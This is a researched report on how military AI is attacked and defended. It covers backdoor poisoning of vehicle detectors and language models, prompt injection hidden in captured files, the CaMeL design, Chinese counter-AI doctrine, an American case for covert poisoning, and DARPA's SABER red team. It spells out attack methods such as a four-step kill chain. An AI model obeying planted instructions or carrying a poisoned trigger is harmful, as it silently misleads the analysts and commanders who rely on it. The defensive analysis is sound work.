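The attacker had to poison a large share of the data, and anyone who tested the detector on correctly labelled pictures would have noticed that its ordinary performance had dropped. In many cases, the detector mistook objects for trucks just as frequently without the patch as with it. Liezenga and colleagues so suspect that the false labels caused most of the damage and that the detector may hardly have learned the trigger. On this evidence, a secret backdoor in a vehicle detector is difficult to create. The researchers warn, however, that subtler methods already work on simple image classifiers and could be adapted to detectors.

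The AutoDetect defence looks for patches before training begins. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. The network was trained on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and strange patches badly. AutoDetect measures the rebuilding error in every small square of the picture and flags the picture if the largest error is far outside the normal range. Given one poisoned and one clean picture from the military set, it would rate the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94% of the time, compared with 90% for the best existing method tested.

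AutoDetect works poorly on patches much smaller than its squares, which were 25 pixels wide. It could barely detect patches of 10 pixels, the size that produced the 39.4% in the table. It also needs some pictures known to be clean, although 99 were enough for the military set. All the patches in the study were digital, and a star painted on a real tank might look too ordinary for AutoDetect to flag.

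### Poisoned text

Language models may be easier to poison, because their developers train them on huge amounts of public text that anyone can add to. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger word.

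A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 did for every size of model tested. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of its training data. In a statement quoted in IT Pro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, Anthropic concluded that success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. If this holds for larger models, adding more clean text won't prevent these attacks.

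The study tested a simple kind of sabotage, in which a trigger makes the model produce gibberish. Users would notice and switch to another tool, though even that disruption could help an enemy who set off the trigger just before an attack. A model that left one missile battery out of its answers without users noticing would be far more useful to an enemy, but the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could train a model to do that. Commercial models also go through a lot of further training, which may weaken a backdoor.

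The pro-Russian Pravda network seems to be trying a crude form of data poisoning on a large scale. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes it as a group of websites and social media accounts that spreads propaganda, apparently to make AI models repeat it. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that popular chatbots cite websites linked to the network. The Pentagon now offers its staff versions of commercial chatbots, so propaganda aimed at the public could also reach military users.

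### Planted instructions

Prompt injection doesn't require access to the model's training. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's question and the document it is working on as a single text, and nothing in it reliably separates instructions from quoted material. Suppose an analyst uploads files from a captured laptop and asks for a list of the fuel depots they mention. If one file contains a hidden instruction to omit a certain depot, the model may return a list that looks complete without it, and the analyst would have to read the files to find out.

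People with no military resources already hide instructions to AI in documents. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* mentions a study of 196,682 CVs, about 1% of which contained such instructions. It also describes a man in Connecticut who was punished for hiding a message to AI models in tiny white type in a court filing.

An enemy can improve the odds of success by planting the same instruction in many documents. If the instruction works only 1% of the time, planting it in 100 documents gives a 63% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. An assistant that keeps notes between sessions may also store a planted claim and use it weeks later. According to IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, this has so far been mainly a researchers' demonstration.

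Greater capability could make a model more or less resistant to planted instructions. A more capable model may be better at recognising that a sentence in a captured file doesn't come from its user, but it is also better at carrying out instructions, including planted ones. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Zou, Lin and colleagues reported on a public competition with 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 succeeded, and resistance was only weakly related to a model's size or general ability.

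Training models specifically to resist injection seems to help. In one set of tests in Anthropic's November 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time, a lower rate than for the competing models. With ten attempts, attackers succeeded about a third of the time. As with image classifiers, published defences have often failed once attackers adapted to them.

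The Pentagon's public comparisons of models have been about other qualities. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He also said that depending on one model had been a mistake. Using several could give some protection, since an instruction that works on one may fail on another, but Zou and colleagues found that successful attacks often carried over between models. Each change of model also makes earlier security tests less relevant, and the Pentagon wants new models in service soon after their release.

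### A design that separates orders from data

One defence tries to make injection harmless even when the model falls for it. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, under the name CaMeL. It uses two language models and an ordinary program that checks them. If an officer asked it to summarise the latest reports on a bridge and send the summary to a certain brigade, it would work like this:

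1. A planning model sees the officer's request but none of the reports. It writes a short program: fetch the reports, summarise them, send the result to the brigade.
2. A reading model sees the reports and writes the summary. It cannot send messages or use any other tool.
3. The checking program runs the plan and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the checking program compares the record with fixed rules. It might refuse, for example, to send a message to an address that came from a report.

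An instruction hidden in a report can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never processes the report. This protection doesn't depend on either model detecting the attack, so an attacker gains much less from cleverer wording.

CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of office tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of system without the defence. Some tasks are hard to plan before reading the material. If an email says "please do the things on the attached list", a planner that can't see the list can't write the steps. Somebody also has to write the rules, and users who must approve too many exceptions may stop reading the requests.

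This is the same choice as the one between systems A and B. If a hijacked task counts as an ordinary failure, the undefended system is better until injections spoil more than about 8% of its tasks, because 77 is about 92% of 84. The threshold is far lower for software that can send orders or change a target list, where a hijacked task may do much more harm than an unfinished one.

CaMeL is less useful against false information. If an enemy plants a report that a bridge is down, the reading model will include the claim in its summary, and the system will send that false summary to the intended brigade. An injected instruction can also distort the summary's wording without adding any forbidden action. These gaps matter in planning software because its output is often advice for a commander. CNAS compares false data left for an enemy's AI to "cognitive land mines". To guard against such data,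 a force needs independent sources and people with time to compare them.

### Human judgement as a target

In *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in *International Security*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) predicted that AI would make people more important. They treat AI as an easier way to make predictions, which means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a launcher. A decision also requires data and judgement about which outcomes are worth pursuing. As prediction becomes easier, data and judgement become more valuable, just as cheap printers increase the demand for ink. A force that relies on AI will therefore depend more on its data and its people's judgement, and an enemy will have more reason to attack both.

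Poisoning and planted text are attacks on data. An enemy can also attack judgement by giving commanders too much to decide, making them distrust good information or creating situations in which their aims conflict. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected the result to be uncertainty, friction and controversy inside armed forces, not the quick robotic wars that others had forecast.

The Iran war gives their argument some support. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that Steven Feldstein, a former US official, said operators have very little time to check whether a proposed target is legitimate. Feldstein also thinks that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking US forces and the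 few tankers that tried to use the Strait of Hormuz. Predictions had become plentiful, but it was hard to judge what the strikes would achieve. But the Americans largely caused this shortage of judgement themselves, and Iran benefited from it without having to attack anyone's judgement.

Language models complicate the theory. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before the military used them to propose courses of action or, if the Guardian is right, to assess whether a strike is legal. These tasks look more like judgement than identifying a launcher does. If officers accept the model's answers without much thought, an enemy can influence their judgement by planting text for the model to read, and the two targets are no longer separate.

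### Why no confirmed case is public

There seems to be no confirmed public case of an enemy poisoning a military AI system or injecting instructions into one during a war. The best-known targeting failure of the Iran war was the strike on a school in Minab, but officials have so far blamed outdated intelligence for it.

The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Tyres on a bomber are visible in satellite pictures, but a planted sentence sits on a classified network, and an analyst who receives a list with one depot missing may never know. A victim that does find out has good reason to keep it secret, and so does an attacker who wants to use the same method again. If you thought there was a 30% chance that a successful attack had occurred, and that any such attack had a 10% chance of becoming public, the lack of reports should lower your estimate only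 to about 28%.

Enemies may also have found that simpler methods were enough. Iran could move its launchers, hide them or build decoys without knowing which language model Maven used. Corrupting a model's training data takes months or years of preparation, and the Pentagon may replace the model before the attacker can use the flaw.

The lack of a known case makes protection harder to fund. DefenseScoop (2026) obtained a March memo that promised Maven "stable funding and resourcing", and CSIS puts the 2027 budget request for Maven and a related network at $2.3 billion. CSIS mentions no share of this for protection against planted data. An official who wanted to spend some of it on such protection, and accept a system that completed fewer tasks, could cite laboratory results but no battle lost to such an attack.

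## China's plan to attack enemy AI, and its American and Russian counterparts

Officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have written for years about how to deceive and disable an enemy's AI. Reports in English call this counter-AI or anti-AI warfare. An official who wants money to protect military AI can cite these writings as the published plans of a likely opponent.

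These writings are good evidence that opponents intend to search for weaknesses in the systems they face, but weaker evidence of whether the attacks would work or whether a more robust model would stop them.

### Data, algorithms and computing power

In May 2025, PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, described a scheme for attacking the data, algorithms and computing power that every AI system needs. Peter W. Singer and Tye Graham summarised it that November in the Defense One article *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*.

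Attacks on data change what the enemy's machines receive. Coatings can alter how a vehicle looks to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and emitters can imitate a different vehicle, including the vibration of its engine. PLA Daily also recommended feeding the enemy junk data and corrupted training examples.

Attacks on algorithms use inputs crafted to exploit a model's weak points. One proposal is to disrupt a model's "reward" signals, the numbers that some AI programs learn to increase, and send the model on fruitless searches. Disrupting rewards may be less promising because designers usually stop a system's learning before troops receive it, which leaves no reward signal to disrupt. A planning program that searches through possible moves would be a better target. KataGo remained confident while it was losing its ring of stones, which is roughly the effect an attacker would want.

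Attacks on computing power can be "hard" or "soft". A hard attack destroys data centres or communication links with missiles or hacking. In 2026, for example, Iranian drones struck data centres in the Gulf. A soft attack floods the area with electromagnetic noise, so the enemy's computers waste capacity on false signals. Suppose a system can examine 1,000 signals an hour and receives 10,000, of which 50 are real. If it picks signals at random, it will examine about five of the real ones.

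PLA Daily advised attacking all three at once. According to the South China Morning Post's *How China’s military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025), Lyle Goldstein, an American specialist on China, found the combination of hard and soft methods "particularly interesting". He thought that the war in Ukraine and an American plan for a "hellscape" of drones around Taiwan had been wake-up calls for the PLA. If an enemy relied on thousands of cheap autonomous drones, China would have a strong reason to look for a single method that works on all of them.

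Singer and Graham also mention a 2024 study by PLA researchers. It is probably *人工智能防御技术研究与启示* ("Research and Enlightenment of Artificial Intelligence Defense Technology"), by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing, since the two lists of soft attacks match. The paper analyses four methods. "Pollution" and "backdoor" strikes are forms of data poisoning. "Confrontation" strikes use adversarial examples. "Reverse" strikes probably mean working out a model's contents from its answers, which could give an attacker a copy to practise on. The paper also proposes a security architecture for AI and recommends better data governance and reviews of how the military uses AI.

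Many of the methods are older than AI.

| Attack | Older equivalent | Most useful protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coatings and emitters that imitate another vehicle | Camouflage and decoys | Training on disguises, a second kind of sensor |
| Corrupted training examples | False reports planted in an enemy's files | Checks on where the data came from |
| Inputs crafted against a particular model | Nothing close | A more robust model |
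| Strikes on data centres and links | Bombing a headquarters | Backups, software that runs on the weapon itself |
| Electromagnetic noise | Jamming | Filters, other frequencies |

Only corrupted training examples and crafted inputs require the enemy to have AI. The other methods are mostly camouflage, bombing and electronic warfare used for a new purpose. The recommended defences can also be traditional. A January 2026 People's Daily article on AI in electronic warfare, summarised by Chinascope, suggests changing radio frequencies, keeping spare communication links and using mobile monitoring stations, along with AI-generated decoys.

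Chinese writers acknowledge the older tradition of military deception. A PLA Daily (2021) column uses the Normandy landings of 1944 as its example of "data deception". The Allies sent twice as many reconnaissance aircraft to Calais as to Normandy, attacked twice as many targets there and dropped twice the tonnage of bombs. A program that predicted the landing site from these figures alone would have favoured Calais, as the Germans did. The columnist expected this kind of deception to spread from people to machines and to continue in peacetime.

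### The trap at Zhurihe

Singer and Graham begin their article with a night exercise at Zhurihe, a PLA training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue Force fired on the Red Force's artillery and appeared to destroy it in waves. As Blue began moving its guns to avoid return fire, exercise control called a halt and announced that Blue had already lost more than half its fire units. Red's commander explained that he had set out decoy guns and what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of real units. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified these as targets, and Blue had revealed its positions by firing at them.

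The trap works because radar can track a shell in flight and calculate where it came from. A decoy that draws artillery fire therefore exposes the guns as well as wasting their ammunition.

Suppose that Red has three convincing decoys for every real gun, and that Blue has a 10% chance of losing a gun each time it fires at a target. Without decoys, Blue would lose an average of 0.1 guns for every real gun it attacked. With decoys, it would have to attack four targets on average to hit one real gun, so it would lose 0.4. If better software let Blue recognise two of the three decoys, its losses would fall to 0.2. These numbers are invented, but in a case like this, resistance to deception clearly adds to combat power.

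The exercise is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Singer and Graham give no date, no number of decoys and no description of what Blue's AI did. The winning commander supplied the explanation, and exercise control decided the losses. Military media also tend to publish exercise stories that teach a lesson, so they would be less likely to report a night when the decoys failed.

More importantly, the account includes no comparison with a Blue Force without AI. A good decoy gun might also fool human observers in the dark. AI may have made things worse by shortening the time between spotting a target and firing at it, leaving less time for doubt, but the account doesn't establish this. The account is best read as an example of what PLA commanders are practising.

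Other Chinese training and research prepare forces to face deception rather than carry it out. In August 2023, a PLA Air Force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills and made its pilots tell them apart. In a 2024 study, Chinese researchers designed a way for underwater drones to ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship.

### Chinese doubts about Chinese systems

Chinese experts who expect to fool enemy AI also worry about their own. For the CSET study *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of the 59, engineers or researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at other universities wrote 12.

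Many of these experts thought that China was behind the United States. They worried about network security, communications in a major war and whether AI systems would be trustworthy. They also described problems that may be especially serious for the PLA, including poor collection and management of military data, a shortage of high-end sensors, and inadequate standards and testing. They feared that untrustworthy AI could kill civilians, hit friendly forces, or start or escalate a war, and some added that it might be less effective in combat.

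That last concern is the complementarity claim, made by people inside a rival's defence establishment. The other concerns mostly don't depend on an enemy. For example, poor data management can make a classifier fire on its own side even if nobody has tampered with the data.

Bresnick cautions that the experts who wrote the articles may not know about secret programmes, and that censorship may have removed the harshest criticism. Criticising the PLA openly can also damage a career, so Bresnick counted recommendations as signs of weakness too. This could exaggerate the problems, since an engineer who recommends better sensors may just want funding for them. The articles also predate the spread of large language models in military planning, so they are a poor guide to the systems China has now.

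A columnist in the military's own newspaper, writing about the risks of AI in war, also warned that algorithms built on large amounts of data were still fragile when the data were poisoned (PLA Daily, 2020). The columnist added that reliability depends on more than design, because breaking into and damaging a potential enemy's systems is normal in war.

The same column predicts that states will risk using AI whose robustness they can't guarantee anyway, because no great power dares to fall behind. The columnist calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by taking the risk whatever the other side does. The prediction closely resembles Scharre's forecast of a "race to the bottom".

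Chinese researchers are working on defence as well as attack. *军事智能数据安全问题* (roughly, "Data Security Problems in Military AI"), a 2024 paper by Lu, Huang and Peng of China's National University of Defense Technology, examines how adversarial examples threaten military data and proposes ways to reduce the risk.

### Teaching officers to overrule the machine

One Chinese answer to unreliable AI is to train its users. In April 2025, according to Singer and Graham, PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify biases in the training data. It proposed adding deception to simulations and running war games with both people and machines, so that officers practise spotting and rejecting bad advice. Later commentary proposed that instructors look at when officers override a wrong algorithm and have them explain why.

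This fits the PLA's stated preference that "humans plan and AI executes", a PLA Daily phrase that the Indian news outlet DT Next took from the South China Morning Post. Machines analyse data and suggest actions, but commanders make the final decisions, partly to guard against errors in systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

Officers who can overrule the machine will sometimes reject good advice. Suppose an officer corrects half of the machine's errors but also spoils 10% of its correct answers. If the machine alone is right 90% of the time, the two together are right only 86% of the time. If enemy deception cuts the machine's accuracy to 40%, the two together are right 66% of the time. With these invented figures, the officer helps only when the machine's accuracy falls below about 83%. An officer who overrules the machine is much like a robust classifier, which is less accurate than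 an ordinary one in quiet conditions but more accurate under attack. Training with deception could improve the results by teaching officers when to be suspicious.

The PLA's procurement complicates this plan. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, which examines the PLA's requests for proposals from suppliers, found that the PLA was seeking decision-support systems at both the strategic and tactical levels. The PLA values these systems partly because they could compensate for what it considers weaknesses in its officer corps. It would therefore be relying on officers whose judgement it doubts to catch the systems' mistakes.

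### An American case for secret poisoning

The official American work that Singer and Graham list is defensive. It includes DARPA's GARD programme, already described, and TrojAI, a project to detect backdoors in AI models run by IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. It also includes federal guidance on managing AI risks and testing systems continuously. *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* (Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, 2022), written for the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, also focuses on understanding and reducing vulnerabilities in the military's use of AI.

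A more aggressive proposal comes from Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, in Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025). Conti argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI, and should do so in peacetime. The article gives his personal views, and its legal argument runs as follows:

1. American law defines covert action as an attempt to influence conditions abroad, including military ones, without openly acknowledging the government's role.
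2. Data poisoning meets this definition if it degrades a foreign military's AI.
3. The president must approve such an operation in a formal finding, and the government must notify Congress.
4. An intelligence agency can lead the operation with the Pentagon's technical help, as in the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound.

The law of armed conflict doesn't strictly apply to such operations in peacetime, but Conti wants planners to follow its principles. Planners would poison only military systems, avoid excessive harm to civilians and act only for a concrete military advantage.

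Conti thinks the surest method would be to recruit an engineer who works on the enemy's AI, though this is also the most difficult and dangerous. Other options are to distort the data slowly, in steps too small to notice, or to plant a backdoor. Conti describes poisoning as taking few resources to carry out and many to defend against. He says it may make errors more likely, but rejects the claim that it would "ensure" misidentification.

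To protect civilians, Conti relies on planners designing the backdoor to act only in clearly defined military situations. The Dutch experiments on vehicle detectors suggest that this is hard, because the poisoned detectors often reported nonexistent trucks even without the trigger. A poisoned detector that overlooks American tanks may endanger only the enemy, but one that mistakes buses for tanks could cause a massacre. Conti acknowledges that the enemy might then blame the United States.

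Counter-AI can cause failures that harm bystanders, and the enemy may keep using the damaged system because it is still destructive. Conti expects this and counts it as a partial success, since the system would perform worse. He also hopes that an enemy that distrusts its AI will return to slower human decisions, which would be much better for civilians than continued use of the corrupted system.

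Public sources cannot show how much offensive work the United States does. Covert action is secret by definition, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a government had adopted Conti's advice.

### Russia, Taiwan and Australia

Russian theorists also write about how AI will affect the conduct of war, and *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares their recent work with Chinese work. Particular Russian methods are easier to identify from practice in Ukraine. Tyres on bombers, painted aircraft and unarmed drones belong to *maskirovka*, the Russian tradition of concealment and deception, which is much older than machine learning. They would also be useful against human observers or simple image-matching software, so they are weak evidence of a separate Russian plan for attacking AI. The Pravda network is closer to such a plan, because its propaganda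 seems designed for AI models to absorb.

China's own systems are also a target. In *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」* ("A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming"), an article in a Taiwanese navy journal, Chang warns that AI could help the PLA fill gaps in its picture of the battlefield. Taiwan plans to preserve its forces partly by hiding them, but the software might find them. Chang recommends polluting the PLA's data and deceiving its systems, much as PLA Daily recommends doing to others. But he also wants Taiwan to build its own AI decision aids, which the PLA could attack in turn.

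Counter-AI may appeal most to countries that can't compete in building AI. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that Australia should specialise in breaking its adversaries' AI, because larger powers will always outspend it. Its two proposed concepts, "Data Deserts" and "Inverse Logic", exploit AI's need for data and for predictable behaviour. The essay exaggerates the spending gap, however. It puts American spending on AI in 2022 at about $875 billion, while its own table gives total US defence spending as $767 billion and pledged annual defence research on AI as at most $2.5 billion. The gap is still large, as Australia's figure is $0.5 billion over a decade.

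If breaking AI takes as few resources as these writers hope, even weak opponents will try it. A military that buys robust systems only because it fears China may then need them against many other enemies.

### NATO and the human element

Kunertova's Atlantic Council report, *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (2026), uses the same three categories as PLA Daily but reaches a less alarming conclusion. Kunertova finds that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, though the consequences grow as commanders depend more on AI. She judges people to be more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power because they fall for fraudulent messages, have biases and may lose skills as they delegate more work to machines.

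The finding rests on documents, expert interviews, a closed workshop in Washington and scenarios. These are reasonable ways to organise expert opinion, but they don't measure how often people fail compared with models. In the Iran war, operators reportedly had little time to check targets, which supports the finding's emphasis on people. But the RAND and KataGo experiments found severe weaknesses that were not caused by human error at the time of use.

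Whether a weakness is new in kind also depends on whether one compares its effects or its repair. The effects of counter-AI are familiar, because the enemy still deceives a force, breaks into its systems or destroys them. A learned weakness, however, can be harder to repair than most older cyber vulnerabilities. An engineer who finds a faulty line in ordinary software can usually correct it, but KataGo's designers trained their program on ring positions and new versions of the ring still beat it.

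Kunertova is more pessimistic about whether armed forces will pay for protection. They increasingly want cheap weapons, and shielding or hardening those weapons adds cost and weight and reduces endurance. She also warns that complex systems can fail on their own in ways that are hard to tell from foreign interference. A force that can't tell an attack from an accident will struggle to decide how much to spend on robustness.

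Kunertova recommends that NATO teach commanders about AI, rehearse backup ways of sending information and agree in advance on what would count as escalation. When workshop participants considered an imaginary attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones, they preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to missiles, hacking or directed-energy weapons. Kunertova also advises NATO to keep the workings of its sensitive AI secret from enemies, though secrecy did little to protect the classifier in RAND's experiment.

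### Intent, products and capability

Doctrine is better evidence of what a military intends than of what it can do, and even the intent is uncertain. Bresnick noted in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for "intelligentized" warfare, its term for war with AI. The May 2025 scheme is apparently part of a newspaper column that had run more than 70 instalments by April 2023, according to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. Many of its ideas may never reach a unit.

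Products are somewhat stronger evidence because somebody has built them. Singer and Graham list Chinese companies that sell camouflage against several types of sensor, inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, and equipment that creates false radar targets. All of these would have been useful before AI. The software on their list, from companies such as Tencent and RealAI, mainly tests and protects models. Its makers could learn from it how to attack foreign models, as Singer and Graham suggest, but companies also need it to protect ordinary commercial chatbots.

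A buyer can use doctrine mainly to estimate how often the enemy would attack and by what means. It does not show how well a Chinese attack would work on an American system. In the earlier example, the robust system, B, was the better choice if the enemy attacked in more than about 18% of engagements. But that example included only deception. The Chinese plan also includes cutting links and destroying computers, which would stop both systems.

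Suppose China attacked in 40% of engagements. If half of those attacks were deception and half disabled the system completely, system A would be right 59% of the time and system B 62%. If only a fifth were deception, A would be right about 58% of the time and B about 55%. A, the more brittle system, would then perform better under the same number of attacks, and the money for robustness would be better spent on spare links and computers. PLA Daily recommends attacking data, algorithms and computing power together, but a buyer would also need to know what share of attacks would target each.

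## DARPA's SABER red team and the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy

A military can learn how an enemy might attack an AI system by attacking it first itself. In March 2025, DARPA announced a programme to do this to military AI under realistic conditions. Ten months later, the defence secretary listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" that slow the military's adoption of AI.

### A cardboard box and a steeper angle

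Developers usually test software on data much like the data it learned from. Two American tests suggest how much this can miss.

A squad of marines spent six days walking in front of a robot's detection system to train it to recognise people. The system came from a programme, described in DARPA's *Squad X*, to improve infantry squads' awareness of their surroundings. On the seventh day, the marines tried to reach the robot and touch it undetected. The system detected none of the eight marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

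Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* takes this story from Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Scharre heard it from Phil Root, a DARPA official, so the details depend on one man's memory. The main result is informative even with only eight marines. If the approaches were independent, a system that caught 31% of such approaches would have only a 5% chance of missing all eight. Some marines worked in pairs, so the evidence is a little weaker than that. Scharre warned that the test did not show what AI could do in 2023.

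The software would probably have done well if engineers had tested it on spare recordings from the first six days, because those also showed people walking. The marines could beat it without a copy of the model or any mathematics, just by guessing what was missing from its training data.

The second test had no opponent. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described it in remarks that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* relayed in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental program first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90%.

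This was distribution shift rather than data tampering, and Simpson blamed the Air Force for having "fed it the wrong training data." The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the result can't show which change hurt performance more.

The false confidence worried Simpson more than the low accuracy. An operator who trusted the program's stated confidence would expect about ten errors in every 100 results and get about 75. A force can ask analysts to check only low-confidence results, but that check would have missed most of this program's errors because they were in its high-confidence results.

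Robustness to a new viewing angle is worth having, since better training data would have improved this program even if no enemy ever interfered with it. That data is hard to collect. Defense One points out that a company can photograph pedestrians from every side, but an air force can't do that with Russian or Chinese missiles. Developers increasingly supplement the real images they have with artificial ones made from them.

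### The rule for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has a rule meant to keep such weapons out of service. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version in January 2023 and requires realistic testing to ensure that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as intended against adversaries who adapt. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, summarised this part of the standard as "suitably robust to adversarial manipulation", according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

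On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, one purpose was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether a new version has replaced the 2023 text.

In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the update shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends the narrower step of tightening the directive's definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

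Even if the 2023 wording survives, a programme office needs a way to check whether a weapon meets it. In 2025, DARPA believed the Pentagon had no adequate way to do this with AI.

### What SABER does

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to build a model red team for military AI, with tools and procedures that other parts of the Pentagon can copy. DARPA's *SABER* justifies this work by acknowledging that the security risks of battlefield AI in operation "remain largely unknown", and that nobody has practically demonstrated the known attacks in operational settings.

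DARPA's earlier GARD programme produced tools for testing defences, while SABER's red team attacks complete vehicles and drones in the field. SABER's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), explains why laboratory results may exaggerate the danger. Researchers usually give the attacker a full copy of the model and perfect control over its input. On a battlefield, the attacker has to get that access and deal with glare, weather, moving cameras and changing angles. RAND's printed patches lost much of their effect for similar reasons.

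Laboratory tests can also miss dangers, because most of them examine only the model. SABER's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that an enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors, the data links and the process of training. A red team might combine several of these:

1. It breaks into a computer and copies the vehicle's vision model.
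2. It uses the copy to design a pattern that the model mistakes for an obstacle.
3. It prints the pattern on material that doesn't reflect glare.
4. It places the print beside the vehicle's route and measures how much the vehicle slows down.

DARPA calls such a sequence an AI kill chain. Every attack must work through the AI, so hacking the camera feed to make the software steer badly is within SABER's scope, but taking over the steering directly is not.

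Three groups take part. Companies develop the attacks and combine them into a toolkit. A government team, which may include specialists from national laboratories, plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. Other research teams supply the vehicles and drones.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | Self-driving ground vehicle | Autonomous drone with rotors |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, heat sensor, satellite navigation, laser scanner, radar | Cameras, perhaps a heat sensor |
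| Red team's aim | Reduce its average speed | Make more reconnaissance and strike missions fail |

Each nine-month exercise includes four experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each experiment takes at least seven days. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, which provides a baseline for judging the new ones. The organisers vary how much the red team knows about the system, from everything to almost nothing. This could show whether secrecy protects a military system in the field any better than it protected RAND's classifier.

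### Keeping score

SABER's main measure is of the red team, not of the system it attacks. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, defines red-team effectiveness as

*R* = 1 / (*θ*<sub>P</sub>*P* + *θ*<sub>T</sub>*T* + *θ*<sub>C</sub>*C*)

Here *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The *θ* terms are weights that sum to 1. A quick, cheap attack that does a lot of damage makes all three quantities small and *R* large. The target for the last experiment is an *R* 40% above the baseline.

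If an attack slows a vehicle from 20 kilometres an hour to 15, *P* is 0.75. With *T* and *C* both at 0.5 and equal weights, *R* is about 1.71. If the red team then learns to produce the same attack in half the time at half the cost, *R* rises by 40% to 2.4, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before.

Counting time and cost makes sense because an enemy cares about both. However, a programme could meet its target without finding any worse weaknesses, so a buyer should ask for *P* separately. Bastian's slides describe 1/*R* as a proxy for security risk, but by this formula 1/*R* falls when attacks improve, so it is more like a measure of safety.

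### Contracts but no published results

Public news about SABER in 2026 has covered contracts, and no exercise results appear to be public. In February, DARPA announced a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and tools for evaluating the results. The programme is secret and DARPA must approve any publication, so a lack of published failures would not be reassuring.

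The programme takes 24 months, starting with four months of preparation. If it began with the BAE contract, the ground vehicle exercise would end around February 2027 and the drone exercise around November 2027. In 2025, DARPA said it would test systems that could be in service within one to three years, so some could reach troops before the red team finishes testing them.

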